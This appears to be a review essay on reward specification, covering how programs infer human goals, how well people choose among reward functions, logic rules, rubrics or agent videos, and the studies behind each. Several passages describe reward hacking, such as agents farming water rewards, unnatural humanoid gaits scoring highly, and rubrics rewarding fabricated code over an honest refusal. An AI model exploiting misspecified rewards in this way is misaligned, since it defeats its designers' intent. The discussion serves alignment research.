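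A developer would want to reject some of the rules they found. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the votes often favoured toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples raised a safety score by 37% without reducing general performance. A developer who relabels them is choosing among interpretations of the data and overruling the one the votes support.

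*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains a reward model's scores, which may differ from the preferences of the people who trained it. The explainer takes two answers and the reward model's ranking of them, then proposes rules, such as answering the question directly before adding context. A language model tests each rule by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", opening with a plain statement that cattle cannot fly raised one answer's score from 0.30 to 3.03, and removing the directness from another lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

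Both edits moved the score in the expected direction for only 38% to 48% of the rules, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Any movement counts, however small, so edits with random effects would pass both tests about a quarter of the time. He and colleagues also report a "preference prediction accuracy" of 82% to 92%, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A judge uses a rule to pick between two answers, but the explainer wrote that rule after seeing the same answers and their ranking. A high score therefore shows that the rule describes this pair, but doesn't show whether it would predict the next one. Of these three projects, the one by Findeis and colleagues tests prediction most directly.

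Preference data also limit which rules anyone can find. Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable only if the paired answers differ on it. If both answers in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, the data contain no evidence about which values people prefer, so no method can extract a rule about that preference.

### A forced choice between wrong candidates

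In the flight example, the menu could safely leave out Alice's true reward function because the program still counted it among the possibilities. Problems arise when the program's possibilities don't include the true reward function.

Suppose Alice's program allows for only two reward functions. Under one, she cares only about price. Under the other, she would also pay $2 to avoid a stop. In fact she has a suitcase and always takes the flight that includes a checked bag, but neither function accounts for bags. She answers 20 questions from the program. Each is a choice between a flight with a stop and a nonstop flight that costs $1 more, and exactly one of the two includes a checked bag.

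With β = 1, someone who minds stops picks the nonstop flight 73% of the time, and someone who cares only about price picks it 27% of the time. Each nonstop pick therefore multiplies the odds that Alice minds stops by *e*, about 2.72, and each pick of the other flight divides them by *e*. If the bag happens to come with the nonstop flight in 14 of the 20 questions, the odds end up at *e*⁸, or nearly 3,000 to 1. The program then assigns a 99.97% probability to Alice minding stops, and it will buy her a nonstop flight with no bag.

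Nothing in her answers would alert the program that the right interpretation is missing. A person who minded stops would pick the nonstop flight about 14.6 times in 20, so 14 looks normal, and the formula treats the other six picks as slips. The result depends little on which flights have the bag. Even if a coin toss decided that, there would be about a 50% chance that she picked one kind of flight or the other at least 12 times in 20, and the program would then be at least 98% sure of one of its two wrong answers.

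### When the machine misjudges what the person could have chosen

A machine can also choose the wrong reward function when the right one is among its candidates. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one the shopper noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

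The researchers simulated this kind of mistake in four grid worlds with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and the robot interpreted it using a wrong list of alternatives. The researchers measured regret against what the robot would have achieved with the right list. The median regret was zero for every type of mistake, so a wrong list often did no harm, but the average varied a lot.

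| The best route was available to | How the robot's list differed from the person's | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Each list had routes that the other lacked | about 0 |
| Only the robot's list | It contained all of the person's routes and more | 0.23 |
| Only the robot's list | Each list had routes that the other lacked | 2.06 |

In the worst case, regret reached 24.7. This happened because a person with only bad routes to choose from will pick the least bad one, which may still be the longest and most lava-covered route on the robot's list. The robot then concludes that the person prefers long routes and lava, when the person wants to avoid both.

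A program can record which candidates it displayed on a menu and still be wrong about which ones the person considered. If someone reads only the first three of ten candidates and chooses one, the program will treat the seven unread candidates as rejected.

Freedman and colleagues point out that one kind of mistake is easy to catch. If the person does something that the robot's model treats as impossible, the list of candidates must be wrong, and the robot should fall back on some safe behaviour. A forced choice from a menu prevents this kind of detection, because the person can only give answers that the program already allows for.

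### "None of these"

Letting people reject the whole menu could bring the alarm back, but only if they notice that something is missing. Alice has no reason to object if the menu shows her two flights and one of them has a bag. If it describes the two reward functions in words instead, she can see that neither mentions bags. Rejecting the menu is therefore likely to work better when people read the candidates than when they compare outcomes, provided that they understand what they read.

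It also works badly with the most informative menus. The pair of candidates that revealed Alice's dislike of red-eyes would both have bought her the wrong flight. She could fairly have rejected both, and the program would have lost the comparison it needed. The program can avoid this by asking her both which candidate is better and whether she would accept either of them. The second answer needs its own model, since the formula for Alice's choices depends only on differences between candidates and doesn't determine how bad a candidate must be before she rejects it.

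The program can also keep a "something else" possibility, even if Alice never presses a button. The simplest version assigns 50% probability to each of her possible answers. The table repeats the suitcase example with this third possibility added and all three equally likely at the start.

| Nonstop picks out of 20 | "Minds stops", two possibilities | "Minds stops", three possibilities | "Something else" |
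|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 99.97% | 83% | 17% |
| 12 | 98% | 40% | 59% |

This helps a lot when her answers look random. It helps much less at 14 picks, where a wrong explanation happens to fit well.

### Larger menus, free text and caution

Adding candidates helps if the new ones don't share the old ones' flaws. Ma and colleagues note that the chance of every draft containing a bug falls exponentially with the number of independent drafts, and that 16 drafts always included at least one that ran. Generating more drafts may not work as well against omissions. If each draft had an independent 10% chance of mentioning bags, there would still be a 19% chance that none of the 16 did. But drafts from one model, given one task description, are likely to leave out the same things. If the simulator doesn't record bags, no draft can reward them.

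Getting varied candidates may require asking for them. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators had received the same instructions. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model would engage with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with a prompt asking for "diverse values". These differed much more in content, for instance in whether they recommended sustainable options, and so gave people more choice on questions of value.

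Freedman and colleagues also recommend erring on the side of a large set, but they mean the set of options that the machine assumes the person had. Enlarging that set requires no extra effort from the person, whereas a longer menu takes longer to read.

With free text, Alice can write "I need a checked bag". Ma and colleagues showed that written comments alone could steer Eureka's drafts closer to what people wanted. Liu and colleagues object that such systems are hard to scale because they rely on human feedback, though a correction that adds a missing concern could help as much as many answers about the concerns already listed. The bigger weakness is that people often can't say what is wrong. Movva and colleagues mention that written reasons tend to be brief or noisy, and that people struggle to describe their own reasoning. A language model also has to turn the comment into a new reward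 function and may misread it. The new candidate should therefore go back to the person, along with a case where it differs from the old ones.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, try to find missing concerns before there are any candidates to choose from. The designer lists the objectives of a task and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction", for example, both turn out to serve "minimise time". The designer then finds something measurable for each underlying objective, and a program works out the weights from answers to preference questions. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of reward terms. The method assumes that all the right terms are included and that the reward is a weighted sum of them.

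It also assumes that answers are reliable. Each answer rules out part of the range of possible weights, and the program only asks questions that the remaining range leaves open. No two answers can therefore conflict, which Shi and Knox present as an advantage. But one mistaken answer can permanently remove the true weights from a range that originally included them, and no later answer will reveal the mistake.

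Acting cautiously across the remaining candidates protects people only where those candidates disagree. Averaging helped the CoinRun agent because one of its two goals was right, and caution kept the robot out of the lava because many of its possible reward functions punished lava. Even if Alice's program judged every flight by whichever of its two reward functions scores it worse, it would still ignore the bag, because neither function gives a bag any value. The program can use the "something else" possibility to detect that its candidates explain her answers poorly, but not to work out which flight to buy. The safest thing it can do then is show Alice the flights and let her book one.

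## Can people pick the right reward function by reading it?

To choose well among reward functions, a person has to work out what an agent trained on each one would do. That can be hard even when the functions are tiny, as with these two:

| Function | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither | Steps without hunger after training, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 0 | 3.25 | 5 | 31.6 |
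| B | −5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 5 | 1.2 |

Both are from Hungry-Thirsty, a game on a 4-by-4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can't eat while it is thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

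A and B differ only in the reward for being hungry but not thirsty. Under B, an agent can earn 1.5 points on most steps by standing at the water and drinking, and agents trained on B almost never ate.

### Eleven practitioners and four numbers

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* reports how well 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between functions like these. They read the rules, took a quiz and played the game. They then saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, along with video clips, and tried to pick the function that best matched the expert's preferences. Each participant made four choices with each of three kinds of help.

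| What participants saw | How often they picked the function that trained better agents | Average workload rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| The functions and an alignment score for each | 93% | 1.96 |
| The functions, the scores and a plot comparing rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

When participants had only the reward functions to go on, six of the 11 did no better than chance. One complained that it was very hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Taking longer didn't solve the problem, since six people spent more time without the score than with it and still chose worse. The task was possible, though, since three others got every choice right from the functions alone.

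In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the better function averaged between about 30 and 52 steps without hunger, and agents trained on the worse one averaged fewer than two. In each of those 11 pairs, the worse function gives a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the better one doesn't. A participant who saw the effect of that reward could have got nearly every choice right. The formula for Alice's choices gives mistakes this large a low probability, but these practitioners made them about a third of the time.

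Forty-four unaided choices by eleven people are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. Even if the choices were independent, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%, and choices by the same person aren't independent. The researchers also favoured functions that rank states by how good they look at the moment, a known source of error, so people might do better on a more ordinary pair. But these participants were specialists who had studied the game and had to read only four numbers. Someone with less training and a page of reward code would have a harder job.

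### How experts misjudge rewards

In an earlier study with the same game, many people got the reward function wrong when they wrote it themselves. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning chose a reward function and a learning algorithm while thinking aloud. Of these, 53% submitted a function that failed to encode the task, so even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing in at least some layouts of the grid.

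The main cause was that 83% of participants used rewards to rate how good each state is. One participant gave 1 to the best state (neither hungry nor thirsty), −1 to the worst (both), 0.3 to being hungry only and −0.35 to being thirsty only. These numbers look reasonable as ratings, but an agent maximises its total reward over time, and the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever.

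Rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on this grid. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on about 90% of steps and loses 1 on the rest, an average of 0.17 per step. An agent that sets off for the food has only a 39% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty. If it does, it earns about 2.7 points on the way and 9 while eating, then loses about 9 on the thirsty walk back. That comes to less than 3 points in about 27 steps, or 0.1 per step, so even a successful trip earns less per step than staying at the water.

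To notice this, a reader has to multiply each reward by how often the agent will receive it. Only 30% of the experts mentioned rewards adding up. A quick test would also have missed some errors. 83% of the submitted functions were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were valid when the two were as far apart as possible. A function that gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms, yet 97% of participants wrote something more complicated.

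Booth and colleagues also found that how well a reward function trains an agent depends heavily on the learning algorithm. They ranked 5,196 functions by their training results, then ranked them again after lowering the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards, from 0.99 to 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07. A person could therefore understand two functions perfectly and still pick the one that trains worse agents with a particular algorithm. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* partly avoids this problem by averaging results over three algorithms and many settings, and the gaps between its functions were so large that chance variation in training probably explains few of the errors. Still, the 65% measures how well people could predict training results, which is slightly different from how well they could recognise the right goal.

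Reward functions for more realistic tasks have similar faults. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines HumanoidBench, a standard set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned comparable rewards. The rating study was small, but hopping backwards is clearly not what the designers meant by walking.

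### What the alignment score measures

The score that raised accuracy to 93% is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches a person's. The program takes pairs of trajectories that the person has compared, adds up the reward that the function gives each trajectory, and checks whether the totals put them in the same order. The score is

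(*P* − *Q*) / √[(*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*)]

where *P* is the number of pairs on which the person and the function agree, *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders, *X* is the number tied only under the function, and *Y* is the number tied only for the person. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1.

The paper's example is a self-driving car with a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky policy that completes the trip safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

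| | Best | | | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Safe trip (10) | Risky driving (4) | Parked (0) | Crash (−50) |
| Person | Safe trip | Parked | Risky driving | Crash |

The four options form six pairs. The function orders five of them the same way the person does and reverses one, risky driving versus staying parked. There are no ties, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

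The score counts disagreements without weighing how serious they are, so 0.67 can look fairly good even when the function is dangerous. If the only options are risky driving and staying parked, a car using this function will take the risky drive and crash one time in ten. A function that ranked staying parked above a safe trip, but otherwise matched the person's rankings, would also score 0.67, and a car using it would never move.

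The score ignores differences between reward functions that don't change the ranking. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, makes a function look different but leaves its score the same. People can also use the score to compare functions without training an agent on each. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 varied trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200, and using 25 trajectories raised this to 0.93.

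But someone has to rank those trajectories first, which means grading behaviour. A full ranking of 12 trajectories settles 66 pairwise comparisons. People chose between two interpretations using a number that summarised those grades, so the increase from 65% to 93% doesn't show that they had become better at reading reward functions. The reported times also don't include the work of producing the ranking.

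The ranking in this study was also unusually good. Instead of asking a human expert, the researchers ranked the trajectories by the number of steps without hunger, the same measure they later used to decide which function was right. The scores therefore came close to being an answer key, and the study had no condition in which a program simply picked the function with the higher score. Real experts make mistakes and change their minds, and the researchers acknowledge that an unreliable ranking could make the score misleading.

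### Adjusting the weights of a reward function

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up study that used preferences from a real person and a harder task. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of clips, and participants watched 15 of these pairs. After each change to the weights, all participants could see the total reward their function gave each clip, and six also saw the alignment score.

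Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% of the time in the group without it. The group without the score also reported a higher workload. Those participants could have counted the agreements themselves, so the score seems to have helped by doing the counting for people.

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042, in a one-sided test), but it comes from very few people. The group without the score had five members, with an average of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20. Those figures are consistent with one participant whose spacecraft landed on the pad nearly every time and four whose spacecraft almost never did. If one more participant in that group had succeeded, its average would have doubled.

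The researchers then had a program search for the weights that maximised a smoothed version of the alignment score on all 148 comparisons. The resulting reward functions achieved 70% landing success. People using the score had reached 63%, after an average of 44 adjustments each, and the usual way of fitting rewards to comparisons reached 50%. Neither result was significantly different from the program's 70%. The game's built-in reward function reached 100%.

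Once someone has graded enough behaviour, it isn't clear that having a person adjust the weights adds anything. A person could still help by noticing that the function leaves out something important, as Alice's program left out checked bags. Neither experiment tested this, because the researchers gave the people and the program the same eight features and assumed they were enough.

### Checking rules written in logic

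Perhaps people struggle because they have to add up rewards, and would do better with rules that permit or forbid behaviour. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A rule might require a robot to stay out of column 3 always, from step 0 to step 20, and to reach row 5 eventually, between steps 10 and 20. Advocates of these languages often say that people can interpret them easily. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none had tested its rules on people other than the authors.

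One test had 62 participants, most of whom knew little about formal logic. Each participant saw 30 combinations of a map and a set of rules for a game of capture the flag, and had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win for the blue team. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy the rules, or that the rules allowed a plan that lost.

Average accuracy was 45%. Guessing at random would have given 33%, but half of the rule sets were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. The 45% slightly understates how well participants did, because those who correctly rejected a rule set for the wrong reason got no credit. It's still a poor result for a language that is supposed to be easy to interpret.

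The researchers presented the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format did not significantly affect accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who knew the field were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

People also accepted the rules they saw more often than not, even when those rules allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Finding one winning plan doesn't show that the rules are valid, because valid rules have to exclude every losing plan.

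Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to fix this by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten sets of rules, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The rules used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols. Before answering, two of the three groups had to draw trajectories that the rules permitted, either three that won to call the rules valid or one that lost to call them invalid. In one of these groups, a program also checked each drawing and rejected any that broke the rules.

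| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing trajectories | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing trajectories, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The extra work roughly doubled the time and made no significant difference to accuracy. These figures leave out eight people who gave up, so they may make all three groups look better than they were. The overall accuracy of 65% can't be compared directly with the 45% from the earlier experiment, because that experiment had three possible answers.

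This time, people were not significantly worse at judging invalid rules than valid ones, so the tendency to accept rules may depend on the task. But the drawings suggest that people still made the same mistake. When the rules were invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn trajectories that obeyed those rules. They understood the rules well enough to find permitted plans that won, then concluded that all permitted plans would win. One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is a good way to look for losing plans. Hurley and colleagues propose that a program could find such edge cases and show them to people.

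Siu and colleagues also propose showing people a menu of several sets of rules and asking which one is valid, so that nobody can accept everything. That could well help, but the follow-up didn't test it. And if every set is wrong, someone inclined to accept plausible rules will probably pick one anyway, even if there is a "none of these" button.

### Rewards in ordinary language

Language models have made it possible to write rewards in ordinary sentences, usually as a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to score each answer for training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports strong gains from this method in medicine and science. Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed general list, which missed what particular questions required. A person checking the rewards would therefore have many rubrics to read.

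Each rubric would be easy to read but could still reward the wrong thing. In an example from *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request rewards lists of beginner vocabulary. To notice the problem, the person checking the rubric would also have to read the conversation and realise how advanced the user is.

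*RubricBench* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a user asks for something impossible. The correct response is to decline, but a rubric written by a language model penalised that response for "missing code" and rewarded a made-up solution. The human-written rubric included a check for whether the task was feasible. The faulty criterion again sounds sensible, because most answers to programming questions should contain code.

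Faults like these can make AI judges less accurate. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved the accuracy of AI judges by an average of 27%. In another test it cites, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%. These results show that people can write better rubrics than models do, but not that they would notice what is wrong with a model's rubric by reading it.

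*iRULER* (2026), a study of people writing rubrics with AI feedback, comes closer to that question. Rubrics averaged 86.3 on one of the study's scales when participants got scores with explanations, 79.7 when they got scores without explanations, and 78.4 when they got written comments. Participants often rated the unexplained scores as less useful than the written comments. Two practitioners in the Hungry-Thirsty study similarly found the alignment score too condensed without the plot. But *iRULER* measures how well people improve their own rubrics, and they already know what those are supposed to mean, unlike someone choosing among a machine's candidates.

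The wording can also change after a person has approved it. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), adding short, concrete examples to expert-written criteria improved agreement between human and AI graders by 3 to 4% when the graders gave yes-or-no judgements. When a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by 15 to 20%, probably because the longer versions shifted the meaning and emphasis. A developer who shows people a concise summary but trains on an expanded version may be training on criteria those people didn't choose.

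Turning words into code creates a larger gap. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, gave the language model Gemini 3 extremely detailed descriptions of the correct reward for three tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to people with diabetes and driving on a highway. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare the model's reward functions with the correct ones. Often, the function the model wrote from a detailed description was no better aligned than the one it wrote with no description of the reward. A person could therefore read and approve an accurate description and still get an agent that pursues something else.

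Their alternative asks for judgements about outcomes. Language models first propose a few measurable features, such as the share of the population in critical condition and the severity of a lockdown. The program then makes up pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features and asks which is better. For example, it might ask whether few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown are better than more cases under looser rules. It uses the answers to work out how much weight each feature should have. The resulting reward functions were much better aligned than those a language model wrote directly. But all the answers came from a known reward function or a language model, so the researchers are still guessing that people would find such pairs easier to judge.

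## Can people tell goals apart by watching behaviour?

People who can't predict behaviour from a reward function could watch the behaviour instead. A program can train an agent on each candidate reward function and show clips of what the agents do. This spares people the arithmetic, but they have to infer each agent's goal from a few clips.

### Four goals in Ms. Pacman

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested how well people can tell agents' goals apart in the arcade game Ms. Pacman. Ms. Pacman eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase her. When she eats an energy pill, the ghosts turn blue for a while and she can eat them too. The researchers trained four agents. One earned a point for each dot, and another earned a point for each energy pill or blue ghost. The third earned half a point for every time step it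 stayed alive, and the fourth lost half a point for every such step, so its goal was to die quickly.

Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. Each question showed a situation from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and the participant named the agent's goal.

| What the explanation showed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during its training | 53.0% |
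| A forecast of its rewards over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| A description of its next action | 28.7% |
| A saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

Guessing among the four options would have given 25%, so only the videos helped much. People who watched them were right 53% of the time. If their mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong options, they would be right about 77% of the time with two options, according to the formula for Alice's choices. The practitioners who read pairs of reward functions were right 65% of the time, although they had a different game and a different task.

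However, participants misjudged some goals more often than others. When shown videos, they recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69% of the time. For the agent that ate dots, they answered "pills and ghosts" 46 times and gave the right answer only 41 times. An agent clearing the maze of dots will also run into energy pills, so a short clip can fit both goals. More worryingly, participants said 21% of the time that the agent trying to die was trying to survive.

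Each of the other explanations did well on one goal at most. Reward forecasts let participants identify the agent that was trying to die, but they only had to notice the minus sign, since no other agent had negative rewards. Descriptions of the next action scored 46.5% for the surviving agent. That score may be inflated, because participants answered "survive" 144 times in 400, although it was the correct answer to only 100 of the questions. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from the ones the network uses.

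Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With descriptions of the next action, participants gave 48 "very confident" answers and got 21% of them right. They also rated their understanding of these descriptions at 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.56 they gave the videos, so asking users which explanation they understood would have been a poor way to find out which one worked.

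Participants saw one clip or picture per question, and the agents made some poor moves. Several participants also said the task or the explanations were confusing. People would probably do better with more footage of more skilful agents.

### Goals that differ only in their weights

The Ms. Pacman goals were quite distinct, but candidate reward functions often contain the same terms with different weights. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this with simulated cars that earned rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. The 127 participants saw eight scenes of each car and judged, for each pair of rewards, whether the car prioritised one or was indifferent.

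One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants who watched clips of randomly chosen moments correctly compared the two rewards 18% of the time, versus 26% for those who watched clips of decisive moments. Guessing among the three answers would have been right 33% of the time. People may have misjudged this because a car rewarded for speed has to change lanes to overtake.

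Other participants saw still pictures with bars showing how much of each kind of reward the car expected from each action. They were right 44% of the time with random moments and 55% with decisive ones, but were no more confident than participants who didn't see the bars. The bars show information that may not be visible in behaviour, but they are only available if the developer builds the agent to estimate each kind of reward separately.

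Someone can correctly see what an agent pursues and still be wrong about its reward function. In the researchers' own version of Ms. Pacman, a dot was worth 1 point, an energy pill 5 and a blue ghost at least 20. An agent trained on these rewards mostly went after dots, because the maze is full of them. A viewer could reasonably conclude that dots were worth the most.

### Choosing a video and adopting its code

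A person who is choosing on their own behalf has an easier task, because they can simply pick the behaviour they like. In-context preference learning, or ICPL, relies on this. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, replace the fitness function in Eureka's search with a person's judgement:

1. A language model writes six reward functions that run.
2. The program trains an agent on each one and makes a video of the result.
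3. A person picks the best and the worst video.
4. The language model receives the two reward functions behind those videos, along with records of how earlier good functions performed in training, and writes six new ones.

After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winning videos. Yu and colleagues count the whole process as 49 comparisons. Each round takes nine, five to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the rest. That makes 45 over five rounds, and the final choice takes four more.

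When a program made the choices using the true score, ICPL matched or beat three standard preference-learning methods on all nine test tasks, even though those methods had 15,000 comparisons each. But 30 reward functions that the language model wrote without feedback also matched or beat those methods on every task. Most of the advantage therefore came from the language model's prior training, and the choices added a smaller improvement.

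Five volunteers then made the choices themselves. The table shows four of their five tasks, and higher scores are better.

| Task | No feedback | Volunteers chose | True score chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot running | 9.35 | 11.14 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid running | 8.31 | 8.39 | 9.23 |
| Robot hand turning an object | 9.48 | 10.74 | 13.23 |
| A second robot hand | 23.88 | 24.13 | 25.03 |

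The volunteers achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement with the four-legged robot, a third with the first robot hand, and less than a tenth with the humanoid. Their gains were much smaller than the variation between runs on three of the five tasks: the humanoid, the second robot hand, and flying a quadcopter.

Human judgement mattered more when the task was to make a humanoid "jump like a real human", for which there is no obvious formula. Most drafts produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which got it off the ground and would have passed a simple test of jumping. A volunteer chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but failed to take off, and later rounds developed this into a jump with bent legs and a lowered upper body. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the final video to the best one made without feedback. But they all compared the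 same two videos, so the vote is good evidence that one jump looked better than the other, and much weaker evidence of how often the method would succeed.

When the volunteers chose a video, the program adopted the reward function behind it. If two functions produce the same jump on an empty floor, but only one penalises landing on a person, their videos will look identical. A volunteer who picks either video approves its whole reward function, including lines that had no effect on what it showed.

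Some goals can't be judged from a video. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robotic dog follows random commands, because viewers couldn't tell whether it was obeying. Training six new agents also takes hours, so people have to wait between rounds. This limits how many different situations they are likely to see.

### Why the examples matter

A self-driving car on an empty road will stay in its lane at the speed limit whether its reward function favours safety or speed. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, looked for more informative examples. Participants watched a simulated car in up to eight traffic situations, then chose which of four manoeuvres it would make in new ones.

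The number of examples people saw made almost no difference to how well they predicted the car's behaviour (a correlation of 0.03), but the kind of example mattered a lot. People who had seen the car cut in front of another car, but never merge behind one, tended to think it would always cut in. They were worse at predicting when it would merge behind than people who had seen neither manoeuvre. A measure that counted relevant examples and subtracted one-sided ones had a correlation of 0.83 with performance.

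The researchers also tried choosing examples for an ideal viewer, who rules out every reward function that would have produced even a slightly different path. This viewer needed only one clip to rule out all the wrong candidates. Real people can't see such small differences, and they seemed to do worse with that clip than with randomly chosen ones. They did best when the researchers assumed that people confuse similar-looking paths and made sure the examples showed every type of manoeuvre. Only this combination did significantly better than random examples, and only just (p = 0.049).

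Several clips can all leave the same question open. Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes. Candidate A counts only minutes, and Candidate B adds a 5-minute penalty for cutting through a playground.

| Trip | Route 1 | Route 2 | A takes | B takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | Route 1 | Route 1 |
| 2 | 8 minutes | 11 minutes, playground | Route 1 | Route 1 |
| 3 | 10 minutes, playground | 18 minutes | Route 1 | Route 1 |
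| 4 | 10 minutes, playground | 13 minutes | Route 1 | Route 2 |

The two robots behave the same way on the first three trips. On trip 2, both avoid the playground, which could look like concern for children. On trip 3, both drive through it, because even with the penalty, B counts route 1 as 15 minutes and route 2 as 18. These trips fit any penalty from zero up to 8 minutes, and watching more trips like them would not narrow that range.

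Trip 4 separates the candidates because the playground route saves 3 minutes, which is more than A's penalty of zero and less than B's penalty of 5. A program that has both candidates can find such a trip by looking for a time saving between the two penalties. If the penalties were zero and 30 seconds, the program would need a trip with a saving of less than 30 seconds, and there might be few real trips like that.

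### Finding cases where agents differ

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) describes a program that looks for such cases by running two agents through the same game. One agent leads, and at every step the program checks what the other would have done. When they differ, the program lets the second agent continue on its own for a few steps, records both paths, then returns it to the leader's path. The agents later swap roles. The program shows people the disagreements that lead to the most different outcomes, judged by how highly the two agents value the situations they end up in. A disagreement over whether to overtake on the left or the right would rank low, because both usually lead to the same place.

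In the first experiment, 74 people compared pairs of agents playing Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and river. One agent averaged 110,000 points and the other two about half that. People who saw separate highlights for each agent struggled to tell which was better. Some thought the best one was indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs. People who saw where the two agents disagreed did significantly better on all three pairs.

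The second experiment is closer to choosing a goal. Its 45 participants watched simulated cars and judged which of two had more of some trait, and the cars' reward functions determined the right answers. The disagreement clips had no consistent advantage. Participants did significantly better with them for one pair, but mainly because the highlights for one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. In another pair, one car was rewarded for both speed and distance from the car ahead, but its lane happened to be empty in the clips. It drove fast, and people underestimated how much its reward depended on distance. So clips can show clearly that two agents differ but leave people wrong about why.

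If the existing environment has no situation that distinguishes the goals, a program can create one. CRED, from Tung and colleagues, does this by changing road surfaces or moving objects around a table. It learned participants' goals more accurately than two simpler methods did, and simulations with ten artificial users help explain why.

When the program only varied its current best guess in a fixed environment, its questions stopped being informative after about eight rounds, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. When the researchers removed either the rival reward functions or the search for good environments, CRED learned more slowly or ended up less accurate.

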